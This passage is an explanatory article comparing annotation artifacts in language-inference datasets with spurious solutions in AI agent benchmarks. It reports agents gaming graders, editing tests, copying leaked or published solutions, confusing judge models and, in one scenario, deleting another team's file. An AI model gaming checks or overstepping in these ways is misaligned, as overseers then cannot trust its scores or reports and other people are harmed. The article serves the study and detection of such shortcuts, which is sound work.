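# What dataset artifacts in language research predict about spurious solutions in agent environments

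## How language datasets and agent environments are built and scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use a machine-learning model's score to measure some ability, such as following an argument or repairing a program. The score is misleading when a model can get it without using that ability. From 2018 on, language researchers found this weakness in several well-known reasoning datasets. The people who wrote the examples had accidentally left patterns in them, called annotation artifacts, that let a model predict the right answer without the reasoning the datasets were meant to test. Researchers then developed methods for finding and removing these artifacts.

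Much testing and training has since moved from datasets of questions to interactive environments. In these, a language model works as an agent, taking one action after another through tools such as a command line or a shop's order system, until a program or another model scores the result. Agents, too, can pass without doing the work, and researchers call pursuing a score this way reward hacking. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build environments. The interviewees consistently described resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality.

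### Sentence pairs written to order

Much of the early evidence on artifacts comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must label the pair. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be true.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reprints an item from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" is an entailment, since one woman and two men make three. "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" is neutral, because it is plausible but the premise doesn't mention her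 family. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" counts as a contradiction, although she may not have sold any yet.

The labels assume that both sentences in a pair describe the same scene. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) give the example of a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if they report the same event. Bowman and colleagues therefore tied each pair to a photograph. They hired about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and showed them photo captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the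 instructions gave "The pets are sitting on a couch" as an example of a false caption. The original captions became the premises and the workers' sentences became the hypotheses, which produced about 570,000 pairs. The labels were balanced because every worker had to write one sentence of each kind.

Workers received a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it, rather than judging an existing hypothesis. Any habit in how people make up false sentences therefore becomes a clue to the label "contradiction". Gururangan and colleagues found that a simple classifier could often recover the label from the hypothesis alone.

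Bowman and colleagues checked their labels by sending about a tenth of the pairs to four more workers each. The "gold" label was the one that at least three of the five people chose, counting the original author. About 98% of these pairs reached a majority, and in 91% the majority agreed with the author. This is good evidence that the labels are correct, but it doesn't show whether the pairs contain artifacts, because a checker who sees both sentences can confirm a label without noticing that one sentence would have been enough.

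### Training sets, test sets and baselines

A model that had memorised its examples would score perfectly on them, so researchers hold some back from training. SNLI has a training set of 550,152 pairs, a development set of 10,000 for choosing between versions of a model, and a test set of 10,000 for the final score. Each photo caption occurs in only one set, so a model cannot recognise a test scene from training. But the sets are not divided by worker, so one worker's sentences may appear in both the training and test sets, and habits common to many workers almost certainly do.

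An accuracy figure also needs a baseline for comparison. The usual one is the majority-class baseline, the score of a program that ignores its input and always gives the most common label. On the SNLI test set, that is 34.3%. The baseline changes if the labels change. To test some older systems, Bowman and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into a single "not entailed" label, which raised the baseline to 66% on SNLI and 71% on SICK, an earlier and much smaller dataset. A program that only measures how many edits turn one sentence into the other scored 71.9% on SNLI, about six points above the baseline, but 65.4% on SICK, which is below the baseline.

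An in-distribution test set comes from the same source and procedure as the training set. In an out-of-distribution test, the designers change something to see whether the ability survives, and what they change determines what the test can detect. MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI, draws its premises from many genres of text. Its "matched" test set uses the genres in the training data, and its "mismatched" set uses other genres. The best of three models that Gururangan and colleagues ran on it scored 77.0% on the matched set and 76.5% on the mismatched set. The small drop could reflect robustness, but a model that relied on the workers' writing habits could also have done just as well on new genres, because workers wrote hypotheses to the same three labels in every genre.

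### The parts of an environment

An agent environment consists of an instruction, a starting state, the tools that the agent may use, and a grader that turns the result into a score. (Usage varies: Barber and Denain call the instruction and grader together a "task" and keep "environment" for the rest. The wider sense is handier when the question is what a score depends on.)

In an invented example, an agent handles requests for an online shoe shop. Its instruction is that a customer wants to exchange the shoes in order 4471 for the next size up, and that it must follow the shop's rules. The starting state is a database of orders and stock, with a page of rules that allows exchanges within thirty days. The agent has four tools, for looking up an order, checking stock, recording an exchange and writing to the customer. In one rollout, meaning one complete attempt, the agent finds that the order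 is twelve days old and the larger size is in stock, asks the customer to confirm, and records the exchange. The grader, a short program, then compares the database with a goal state that the task's author prepared, which contains one new exchange, for the right order and size, and no other changes. The score is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. If six of eight rollouts match, the pass rate is 75%.

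Real customer-service environments are similar. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays the customer, the agent gets a written policy to follow, and the grader likewise compares the final database with an annotated goal state. Terminal-Bench, a standard benchmark for command-line work, has 89 hand-made tasks. Each task has an instruction, a container (a packaged computer system that starts out the same for every attempt), a suite of tests that grades the attempt, and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026).

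Scoring is harder in agent environments than in SNLI, where it only requires comparing a predicted label with a reference label. An agent environment's grader has to distinguish success from failure across a vast number of possible end states, and whoever writes it has to guess in advance what success will look like.

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, grades solutions with tests from existing software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. An issue on GitHub is a bug report or feature request. A pull request is a proposed code change, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, which suggested that the contributor had written a test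 for the fix. They then ran those tests before and after applying the fix. They dropped every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, and any that would not install or run. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty pull requests collected.

In each task, the instruction is the text of the issue, and the starting state is the project as it stood before the fix, about 3,000 files on average. The agent edits the code and the grader runs the tests. A solution passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the tests of older functions, a median of 51 per task, still do. The problems arose in real projects, and a contributor wrote the tests alongside one particular fix, without other people's solutions in mind. This leaves room for flaws that tasks made for a benchmark might not have.

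At the other extreme, a language model writes the environments from scratch. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) prompted a model with about 100 topic keywords, eight times each, to write small programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. In one program, the solver is given a grid of random numbers and must find the path from corner to corner with the smallest total, which the program also computes to check the answer. After filtering, 418 programs remained, and these supplied 16,000 training puzzles. All puzzles from one program share a checker, so a mistake in the checker would recur in every one of them. Such a mistake would be more like a crowd worker's habit, which recurs across many examples, than like a single wrong label.

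### Learning from a score

The same environment can be used to test a model or to train one, and demand is greater for training. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training use outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Some developers train a model to imitate successful rollouts. Pi and colleagues did this with generated tasks in Terminal-Bench's file format, and their largest model's score rose from 3.4% to 27.4% on the current version of the benchmark. The generated tasks have tests but no reference solutions, which the team considered too hard to produce without human checking.

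The main use, however, is reinforcement learning with a checkable reward. The model attempts a task several times, the grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The model learns from the scores alone, so nobody has to supply an example of how to do the task.

"High-scoring" needs a point of comparison. An older algorithm trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt should go. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the attempts at one task with each other. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the credit of rollout i is

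Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. A positive Aᵢ makes the model's choices in that rollout more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. When the grader scores only the end result, every step in the rollout gets the same credit, the careless ones along with the decisive one.

With rewards of 0 and 1 the formula simplifies. If a share p of the group passes, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so each pass earns √((1 − p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1 − p)). For groups of eight this gives:

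| Passes out of 8 | Credit for each pass | Credit for each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no passes | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | no failures |

In the top and bottom rows, all rewards in the group are equal, so each one equals the mean, every credit is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that, for agents that look things up, such a group contributes nothing "however many of those rollouts were wrong". *DAPO* (2025), a refinement of GRPO, discards tasks on which all attempts pass or all fail, and samples others until the batch is full. Adding that step raised the trained model's score on a mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. Environment buyers use similar criteria. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted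 a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

The formula gives more credit to rarer passes, regardless of how the agent obtained them. If only one rollout in eight passes, and it does so by a shortcut, the shortcut gets the largest credit in the table. If all eight pass by the shortcut, the credit is zero, so training on that task doesn't correct the behavior. A task with a 3% pass rate looks usefully hard even if every pass is spurious.

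### Testing what an agent has learned

Agent researchers also separate training tasks from test tasks, but in different ways. Jimenez and colleagues took training data for their own models from 37 projects that do not appear in SWE-bench. *EnvHarness* (2026) uses 100 tasks from one subset of SWE-bench for training and 407 from another for evaluation, so the test issues are new but come from the same projects. *EnvOpt* (2026) splits a successor of τ-bench in half. It uses results on the public half to revise the training environments and keeps the private half hidden until the final comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a strict split by environment, not just by task.

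An agent's measured improvement depends heavily on whether it is tested in the environment it was trained in. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small models with GRPO in one of five environments and tested them in all five. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on household tasks in a text game went from 27% to 92% on other tasks in that game, but gained 3 points on average in the other four environments. A model trained in a grid world improved there by 22 points but fell from 29% to 10% at web shopping.

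Xi and colleagues link the weak transfer to differences in background knowledge and in what the agent can see and do, so the experiment does not support reading the gap as a sign of shortcuts. An agent that had learned to tidy a simulated kitchen without shortcuts would still have no reason to shop well. A high score on new tasks in the same environment is not evidence against shortcuts either if those tasks share a flawed grader with the training tasks. MultiNLI's mismatched test set has a similar problem, because it covers new genres but shares annotation artifacts with the training set.

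There is reason to expect the older findings to carry over to agent environments, because in both settings one procedure produces many items and training pushes a model toward whatever earns the score. But an SNLI artifact is in the text of the example, so every model that reads the example is exposed to it. An agent has to find a shortcut through its own actions before training can reinforce it, and the flaw may be in a grader that the agent never sees. Flaws in tasks may therefore not behave like flaws in datasets.

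## What makes a correlation an artifact and a passing solution spurious

Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation in text an artifact. Film reviews that contain the word "amazing" are mostly favourable, so a model that relies only on that word will label many of them correctly. Some researchers consider the word's link with praise an artifact, while others think the model has learned something true about English.

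### A test for suspicious words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, took the stricter view. They argue that in a task that tests language understanding, no single feature of the input should carry any information about the label. If xᵢ is a feature, such as the presence of a word, and the task has k labels, then every label y should satisfy

p(y | xᵢ) = 1/k.

They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. They reason that a sentence's meaning depends on how its words combine. "Amazing" can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and a competent reader allows for that. So any word that predicts the label by itself is suspect, whether the link looks accidental ("cat" and contradiction in SNLI) or natural ("amazing" and praise).

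In Gardner and colleagues' model, such links arise because people discard some of the examples they think of. Suppose 100 candidate reviews contain "amazing", half of them positive and half negative, and the writer rejects one in five of the negative ones. That leaves 50 positive and 40 negative, so the word goes with the positive label 56% of the time. If the writer rejects a share r of the negative ones, the positive share is 1/(2 − r). The model approximates the outcome and isn't meant to describe the writer's psychology. Under this model, collecting more examples from the same people makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't bring the share back to 50%.

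To detect it, they use a standard test for proportions. If a word occurs in n examples, and a share p̂ of those has a given label, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the share that chance would produce, or 1/3 in SNLI. Take an invented word that occurs in 400 examples, 180 of them contradictions. Then p̂ is 0.45, the denominator is 0.0236, and z is 4.95. For a single word chosen in advance, chance would produce a result this extreme less than once in a million times. But SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, and with that many tests some words will stray far from a third by luck. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which puts the cut-off for z at about 4.96. The invented word just misses it. With 181 contradictions instead of 180, z would be 5.06 and the word would count as an artifact.

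The share a word needs in order to reach the cut-off depends on how common it is:

| Examples containing the word | Share with one label needed to reach the cut-off |
|---|---|
| 100 | 57% |
| 400 | 45% |
| 4,000 | 37% |
| 40,000 | 34.5% |

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they predict a label, with an arbitrary minimum word frequency. This method finds extreme cases but misses very common words with a mild bias. Ranked by the z-statistic instead, the most suspicious words for the neutral label are "for" and "to", and the most suspicious word for entailment is "there".

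A bias can be statistically certain and still too small to matter, like the one in the table's last row. So Gardner and colleagues also checked whether models learn these word biases. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z-statistics and the 50 with the lowest, and gave each word alone to a model trained on SNLI. On average, the model gave the label a higher probability for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The difference was only 2.2 points for a model trained on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers concede, and a model may treat the same word differently inside a sentence.

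### Words that predict and words that matter

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that this definition groups together two different kinds of correlation. Suppose a set of reviews comes from people who like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. Both "pizza" and "amazing" then predict praise in the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the sentence favourable, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Both words are therefore informative about the label, but the label is invariant only to the change of food. The link between "pizza" and praise would disappear among reviewers with other tastes, whereas the link between "amazing" and praise would break only if the word changed its meaning.

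A label can also depend on a word that doesn't predict it. Suppose half the favourable reviews say "great" and half say "not disappointing", while half the hostile ones say "disappointing" and half say "not great". No single word predicts the label, yet adding or removing "not" reverses it. Real text is almost never this balanced, so nearly every word is informative to some degree, without any bias on the writer's part. Eisenstein therefore calls informativeness "necessary but insufficient" for a spurious correlation, and recommends removing features that are informative although the label doesn't depend on them. Finding those features takes knowledge of the subject as well as word counts.

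Gardner and colleagues had partly answered this in advance. They grant that a system built to sort reviews should use the word "amazing", and they apply their condition to tests of whether a machine understands how sentences express sentiment. They also found an exception in their own data on phrases that could attach to a verb or a noun, as in "ate spaghetti with forks" and "ate spaghetti with meatballs". English almost always determines the attachment when the verb is "have" and the preposition is "of", so they did not count that pair as an artifact. This concedes much of Eisenstein's point, because they relied on knowledge of English rather than the z-statistic to make the exception.

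Negation is a hard case for both criteria. A "not" in the hypothesis often turns an entailment into a contradiction, so the label isn't invariant to it. But a model that reads only the "not" hasn't compared the two sentences. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) treats negation as a separate type of spurious feature, one that the label really depends on, and argues that neither criterion suits it. Asking where the correlation comes from is more helpful. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that negation correlates with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

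Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accepted that single words can mislead a model and asked whether balancing could remove all such correlations. In one example, the training phrases "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still memorise the pairs, learn that "very good" is positive, and get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this, but every pair would then occur equally often with both labels, which would remove the signal the model needs to learn along with the artifacts.

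Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that full balance is desirable. People rely on defaults, such as that an elephant is taller than a zebra, whenever a text leaves something out, and a model trained on perfectly balanced data would have none. This argument is stronger for training sets than for test sets, because a test can reasonably withhold a default that a model should have, to see what else the model can do. They accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and helps models generalise, but they do not believe it can remove all of them.

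So the z-statistic is a good way to find correlations that may be artifacts. A flagged correlation is an artifact if it comes from how people made the dataset and if a model that uses it skips the reasoning under test. Researchers have to establish both by other means.

Agent benchmarks are small, which creates another problem for the test. Suppose a cue occurs in ten of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and always points to the same one of three possible actions. The probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 59,000, but the SNLI cut-off, which accounts for testing 28,000 candidate cues, is 1 in 2.8 million. The test would therefore miss the cue unless the investigator started with only a few hundred candidates.

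### Four ways to pass without doing the work

With agents, the question is what earns a score rather than what predicts a label. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes two conditions for a sound evaluation. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded. A spurious solution violates one of these conditions, and it can do so in four ways.

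One is a misleading cue in the input, which is the most similar to a text artifact. Suppose every exchange the agent should refuse in the shoe shop's tasks happens to come from a customer with no earlier orders. An agent can learn to refuse new customers without ever reading the thirty-day rule. The grader correctly accepts its answers, but the score no longer shows whether the agent can apply the rules.

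A hollow result passes the grader but lacks the substance of the task. The airline tasks in τ-bench include requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Code can also be hollow if it passes the tests without working properly. Hollow implementations were the most common exploit in *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of 331 terminal tasks with known flaws.

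An agent may also find an answer in a stray file or on the internet, which Hamin and Edelman call solution contamination in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. In 2025 they searched for cheating in the logs of past evaluations by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where they work. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must recover a secret string, at least 0.3% of the logs contained a success that came from looking up a published solution. Even part of an answer can be enough, as when an agent described in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) adjusted its output until it matched a leaked fragment of the expected result.

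The last way is for the agent to interfere with the grader, acting on the scoring process instead of the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) sorts such episodes into six categories, one of which covers attempts to avoid a bad score by disrupting the evaluation.

Hamin and Edelman group hollow results and interference as "grader gaming". The highest rate they found, at least 4.8% of logs, was on an internal version of CVE-Bench. In that benchmark, an agent must break into a server through a particular known weakness, and some agents produced the required effect by cruder means. Hollow results and interference need different remedies, even though they share a label. Tests must be improved to catch hollow results, while preventing interference requires keeping the grader where the agent can't touch it. A held-out check will expose a hollow result and usually interference. It won't expose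 a copied answer or a lucky cue, because the result is correct, so somebody has to read the rollout or alter the task to detect those.

### Hard cases

Suppose the customer's order in one of the shoe shop's tasks is forty days old. The rules forbid an exchange, but the author misread the date and wrote a goal state that includes one. An agent that follows the rules fails, while one that makes the author's mistake passes. This is a label error, which differs from a shortcut because correct work fails. When a task has a shortcut, an honest solution usually passes too. But if the author made the same mistake in fifty tasks, the error would become an artifact, because an agent trained on them would learn to grant every exchange.

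Suppose an agent has to repair a bug in a well-known program and recalls the fix that the project adopted years ago. The fix works, but the answer came from the model's memory, not the environment, so the task's author can't prevent such recall by removing files. CAISI distinguishes recall from solution contamination because an agent can look up an answer that appeared after its training ended. The score overstates how well the agent diagnoses bugs, but the same task would be sound for a model that had never seen the fix.

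A solution can also surprise the task's author without being spurious. For example, an agent asked to speed up a daily sales report might notice that most of the figures never change and store them, when the author expected a faster calculation. The report is still correct on any day's data and would satisfy whoever asked for it. The solution would be spurious if the agent had instead stored the finished report for the one day that the grader checks. Testing on data that the grader did not use would distinguish the two solutions.

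The author's purpose still matters here. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, judges cheating by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking an unstated rule. If a benchmark were meant to measure skill at fast calculation, the agent that stored the unchanging figures would be a problem even though the customer got a good report, because the evaluator wouldn't have measured that skill.

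Finally, imagine an agent that rewrites how a calendar program handles dates, tests its work and reports that it has finished. It has overlooked leap years, and the grader doesn't check them. This is a spurious solution because the grader accepts a program that is still broken, but it isn't reward hacking because the agent was trying to do the task. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* makes the same distinction between an unearned pass and reward hacking, and requires evidence of deliberate exploitation for the latter. The distinction matters for judging the model, but the benchmark is equally inaccurate in either case, and a training algorithm such as GRPO would reinforce either behavior.

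### Flaws that occur only once

A classifier trained on SNLI learns from hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs, and a cue helps it on the test set only if that cue appeared with the same label many times in training. Because artifacts have to recur in this way, a researcher can find them by counting how often a cue appears with each label.

A capable agent can use a flaw that occurs only once. CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution to a Cybench challenge in a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident. The agents came across it while exploring the files, and counting features across tasks would not have revealed it beforehand. The agents' ability to use one-off flaws is the main difference between the two settings, because older methods that look for regularities can find only flaws that repeat.

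Agents also learn to exploit recurring flaws. During training on *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of changing environments, an agent learned to write output that confused the judging model into accepting wrong results. The weakness affected a whole category of search tasks, so what worked on one task also worked on the next, much as a worker's habit recurs across SNLI pairs. Adding a check to the grader stopped this.

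An agent can't learn from training about a leak in a task it has never seen, but training may reward the habit of searching for leaks, which would help the agent wherever a new task has one. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists among the patterns in recent evidence that successful cheating reinforces reward hacking. If agents do learn this habit, the common element across tasks is the agent's behavior rather than a feature of the tasks, and a researcher would have to look for it in rollouts.

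### Opportunity and propensity

The number of spurious passes in an evaluation depends on how many tasks contain a shortcut (opportunity) and how often the agent takes one (propensity). Research on text already measures both. Gardner and colleagues use a z-statistic to measure the shortcuts in a dataset, and one-word inputs to test which of them a particular model has learned.

With agents, it is easy to confuse attempted exploits with successful ones. CAISI found that every model it examined had tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench challenge, but none had succeeded. Several models also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks, but the scoring system restores the tests before grading. A count of spurious passes would miss all of these attempts. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairs, avoids the confusion by reporting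 attempts, exploits and successful exploits separately.

Researchers can measure opportunity by maximizing propensity. The agents in *Terminal Wrench* were told to look for ways to pass without solving the task, so their successes show which tasks have flaws but are little evidence of what an agent would do unprompted. To measure propensity, researchers hold opportunity fixed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants a detectable flaw in each task and records how often models use it. Researchers can also make the task impossible, so that any pass must be a cheat. NIST reports that when researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic did this with common benchmarks, some leading models cheated in a majority of cases.

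Instructions change propensity as well. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks, with the same flaws, under three prompts. Cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary prompt to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned of automatic failure. However, four models cheated more after a warning.

The differences between models are larger still. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

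Every model faced the same scenarios, so differences in opportunity can't explain the spread in scores. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, so its 0.8% is unlikely to result from failing to notice the flaws. Small gaps in the ranking mean little, since Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than spurious solutions. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share, and it deletes a large file that another team is using. The deletion does free the space, so the agent is faulted for the harm it causes in doing so.

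A low rate of cheating is weak evidence that a task is sound, because the same task might yield hardly any spurious passes with GPT-6.2 Astra and many with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### The argument for transfer

The case for expecting the findings about text to hold for agents rests on three premises:

1. People who write examples leave regularities in them.
2. Whatever is trained on a score will use the cheapest regularity that earns it.
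3. Writing tasks for agents resembles writing examples for a dataset.

If all three are true, sets of agent tasks will contain shortcuts that result from how the task writers worked, agents will learn those shortcuts, and methods that exposed artifacts in text will have a good chance of exposing the shortcuts too.

The premise about authors is well supported for text. Adding more writers doesn't refute it, since Gardner and colleagues' analysis suggests that personal habits cancel out only when they are unrelated, and writers who share instructions share some of their habits. For agents, Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found task validity problems in seven and outcome validity problems in seven. This shows that flaws are common, but not that they follow a pattern. The premise would fail if, across several thousand tasks from one authoring pipeline, no cue predicted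 the right action better than chance and flaws in one task's grader did not help predict flaws in the next.

The premise about optimisers is too strong. Gray Swan's scenarios offer every model the same shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra almost never takes them. Kouremetis cut cheating by three quarters by changing the wording. It is more plausible that training reinforces the easiest route among those the agent tries, and that other training can make the agent less inclined to try some of them. Consistent with this, *principled interpretability of reward hacking*, a preliminary study of models playing chess and tic-tac-toe, describes the decision to cheat as a kind of cost-benefit analysis. Rogero also reports that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when easier paths are closed.

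Even the weaker version can't be tested unless "cheapest" is defined in advance, for example as the fewest steps or the least computation. Otherwise, any route an agent takes can be called the "cheapest" after the fact. Under such a definition, the premise would be false if agents trained on tasks with a known shortcut kept taking a longer, intended route even after their rollouts had included the shortcut and scored with it.

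The resemblance between writing tasks and writing datasets is the least secure of the three. Zhu and colleagues note that agent tasks, unlike labelled datasets, have a complicated setup of tools and software and results with no fixed form. Many flaws come from these two features. In CAISI's evaluations, the evaluators had allowed internet access for installing software, so agents could also look up newer versions of the code they had to repair. That flaw did not come from anyone's writing habits. If most shortcuts had causes like this, and the authoring pipeline did not predict which tasks had shortcuts, the premise would be false. Agents might cheat just as often, but methods designed to find writers' habits would target the wrong cause.

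The resemblance also varies with the pipeline. It is fairly close for RESYN's model-written puzzles and much weaker for SWE-bench, whose issues were not written as test items.

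## Baselines that see only part of the task

The simplest way to look for a shortcut is to hide part of the input and see how well a model still scores. Researchers call a model or agent tested this way a partial-input baseline. If it does well, the hidden part wasn't necessary for the score, even if the task's designers meant it to be. Researchers first used the method on sentence pairs, and within a year they had applied it to agents that move through simulated buildings. For language agents with tools, they have mostly run cruder tests, such as scoring an agent that does nothing.

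### Predicting the label from the hypothesis

In natural language inference, the usual partial input is the hypothesis. No label follows from a hypothesis alone, so *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) calls the prediction problem ill-defined. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe four steps: choosing the part of the input to keep, cutting every training and test example down to it, training a new model from scratch on what remains, and testing that model. Retraining matters because a model that has seen only pairs might fail on a lone hypothesis simply due to the unfamiliar format.

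Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words and otherwise ignores their order. Its accuracy on hypotheses alone was far above the majority-class baseline:

| Test set | Majority class | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

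Two other classifiers gave similar results, and Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten inference datasets that year.

Some of these predictions are lucky guesses. Suppose each hypothesis either reveals its label or doesn't, which is a simplification. If a program that knows nothing scores b and the baseline scores s, the share of hypotheses that reveal their label is

(s − b) / (1 − b).

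Correcting for lucky guesses gives 50% for SNLI and 29% for the matched MultiNLI set. Gururangan and colleagues include those guesses when they say that artifacts suffice to classify two thirds of SNLI.

The words that predict each label show how the workers wrote the hypotheses. Entailed hypotheses tend to replace a specific dog, guitar or beach with a general term such as "animal", "instrument" or "outdoors". Neutral ones add details that the photo might not show, with words such as "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because". Contradictions contain "nobody" and "no", but also "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs. The instructions may have prompted some of these habits. The sample entailment they gave was "There are animals outdoors", which contains two of the predictive words. Their sample neutral sentence had puppies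 running "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses like this are typical of neutral hypotheses throughout the dataset.

The natural measure of a clue's strength is p(label | word), the share of the hypotheses containing a word that have a given label. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by a related quantity, pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))] = log [p(label | word) / p(label)].

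A word that is independent of the label has a PMI of 0. In SNLI, where p(label) is about 1/3, a word that occurs with only one label has a PMI of about log 3 with that label.

They printed a different measure beside each word, p(word | label), which is the share of a label's hypotheses that contain the word. This share can be tiny even when the word is an excellent clue to the label. For example, if a word occurred in 1.2% of contradictions, 0.2% of neutral hypotheses and 0.1% of entailments, and each label had the same number of hypotheses, p(contradiction | word) would be 1.2/1.5, or 80%.

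A rare word can look like a perfect clue by chance, so the paper adds 100 to every count before ranking the words. A word that occurs ten times, always in contradictions, then has an adjusted share of 110/310, or 35%, barely above a third. A word that occurs in 800 contradictions, 150 neutral hypotheses and 50 entailments still has an adjusted share of 900/1,300, or 69%.

Each of the five words most indicative of contradiction in SNLI occurs in at most 3.2% of contradictions, so fastText must have combined many clues to reach 67% accuracy. Length is another clue. Half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Workers seem to have produced some entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with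 0.2% of other pairs. A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect this overlap because it isn't given the premise.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set into the examples that fastText got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of their three full models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. It scored 87.6% and 64.1% on matched MultiNLI. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

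The gap fits that conclusion, but the hard examples may also be hard for other reasons, such as subtle wording. fastText scores zero on the hard examples because they were selected as the ones it gets wrong. A model that used only the same clues would also score close to zero there, so a model that gets 72.7% must be using something else, quite possibly the premise.

### What high and low scores prove

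In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models given the full input use the premise. They compare a model to a student who practises on exercises that allow cheating. Covering half of each exercise forces the student to cheat, but a student who sees the whole exercise may still learn to do it properly.

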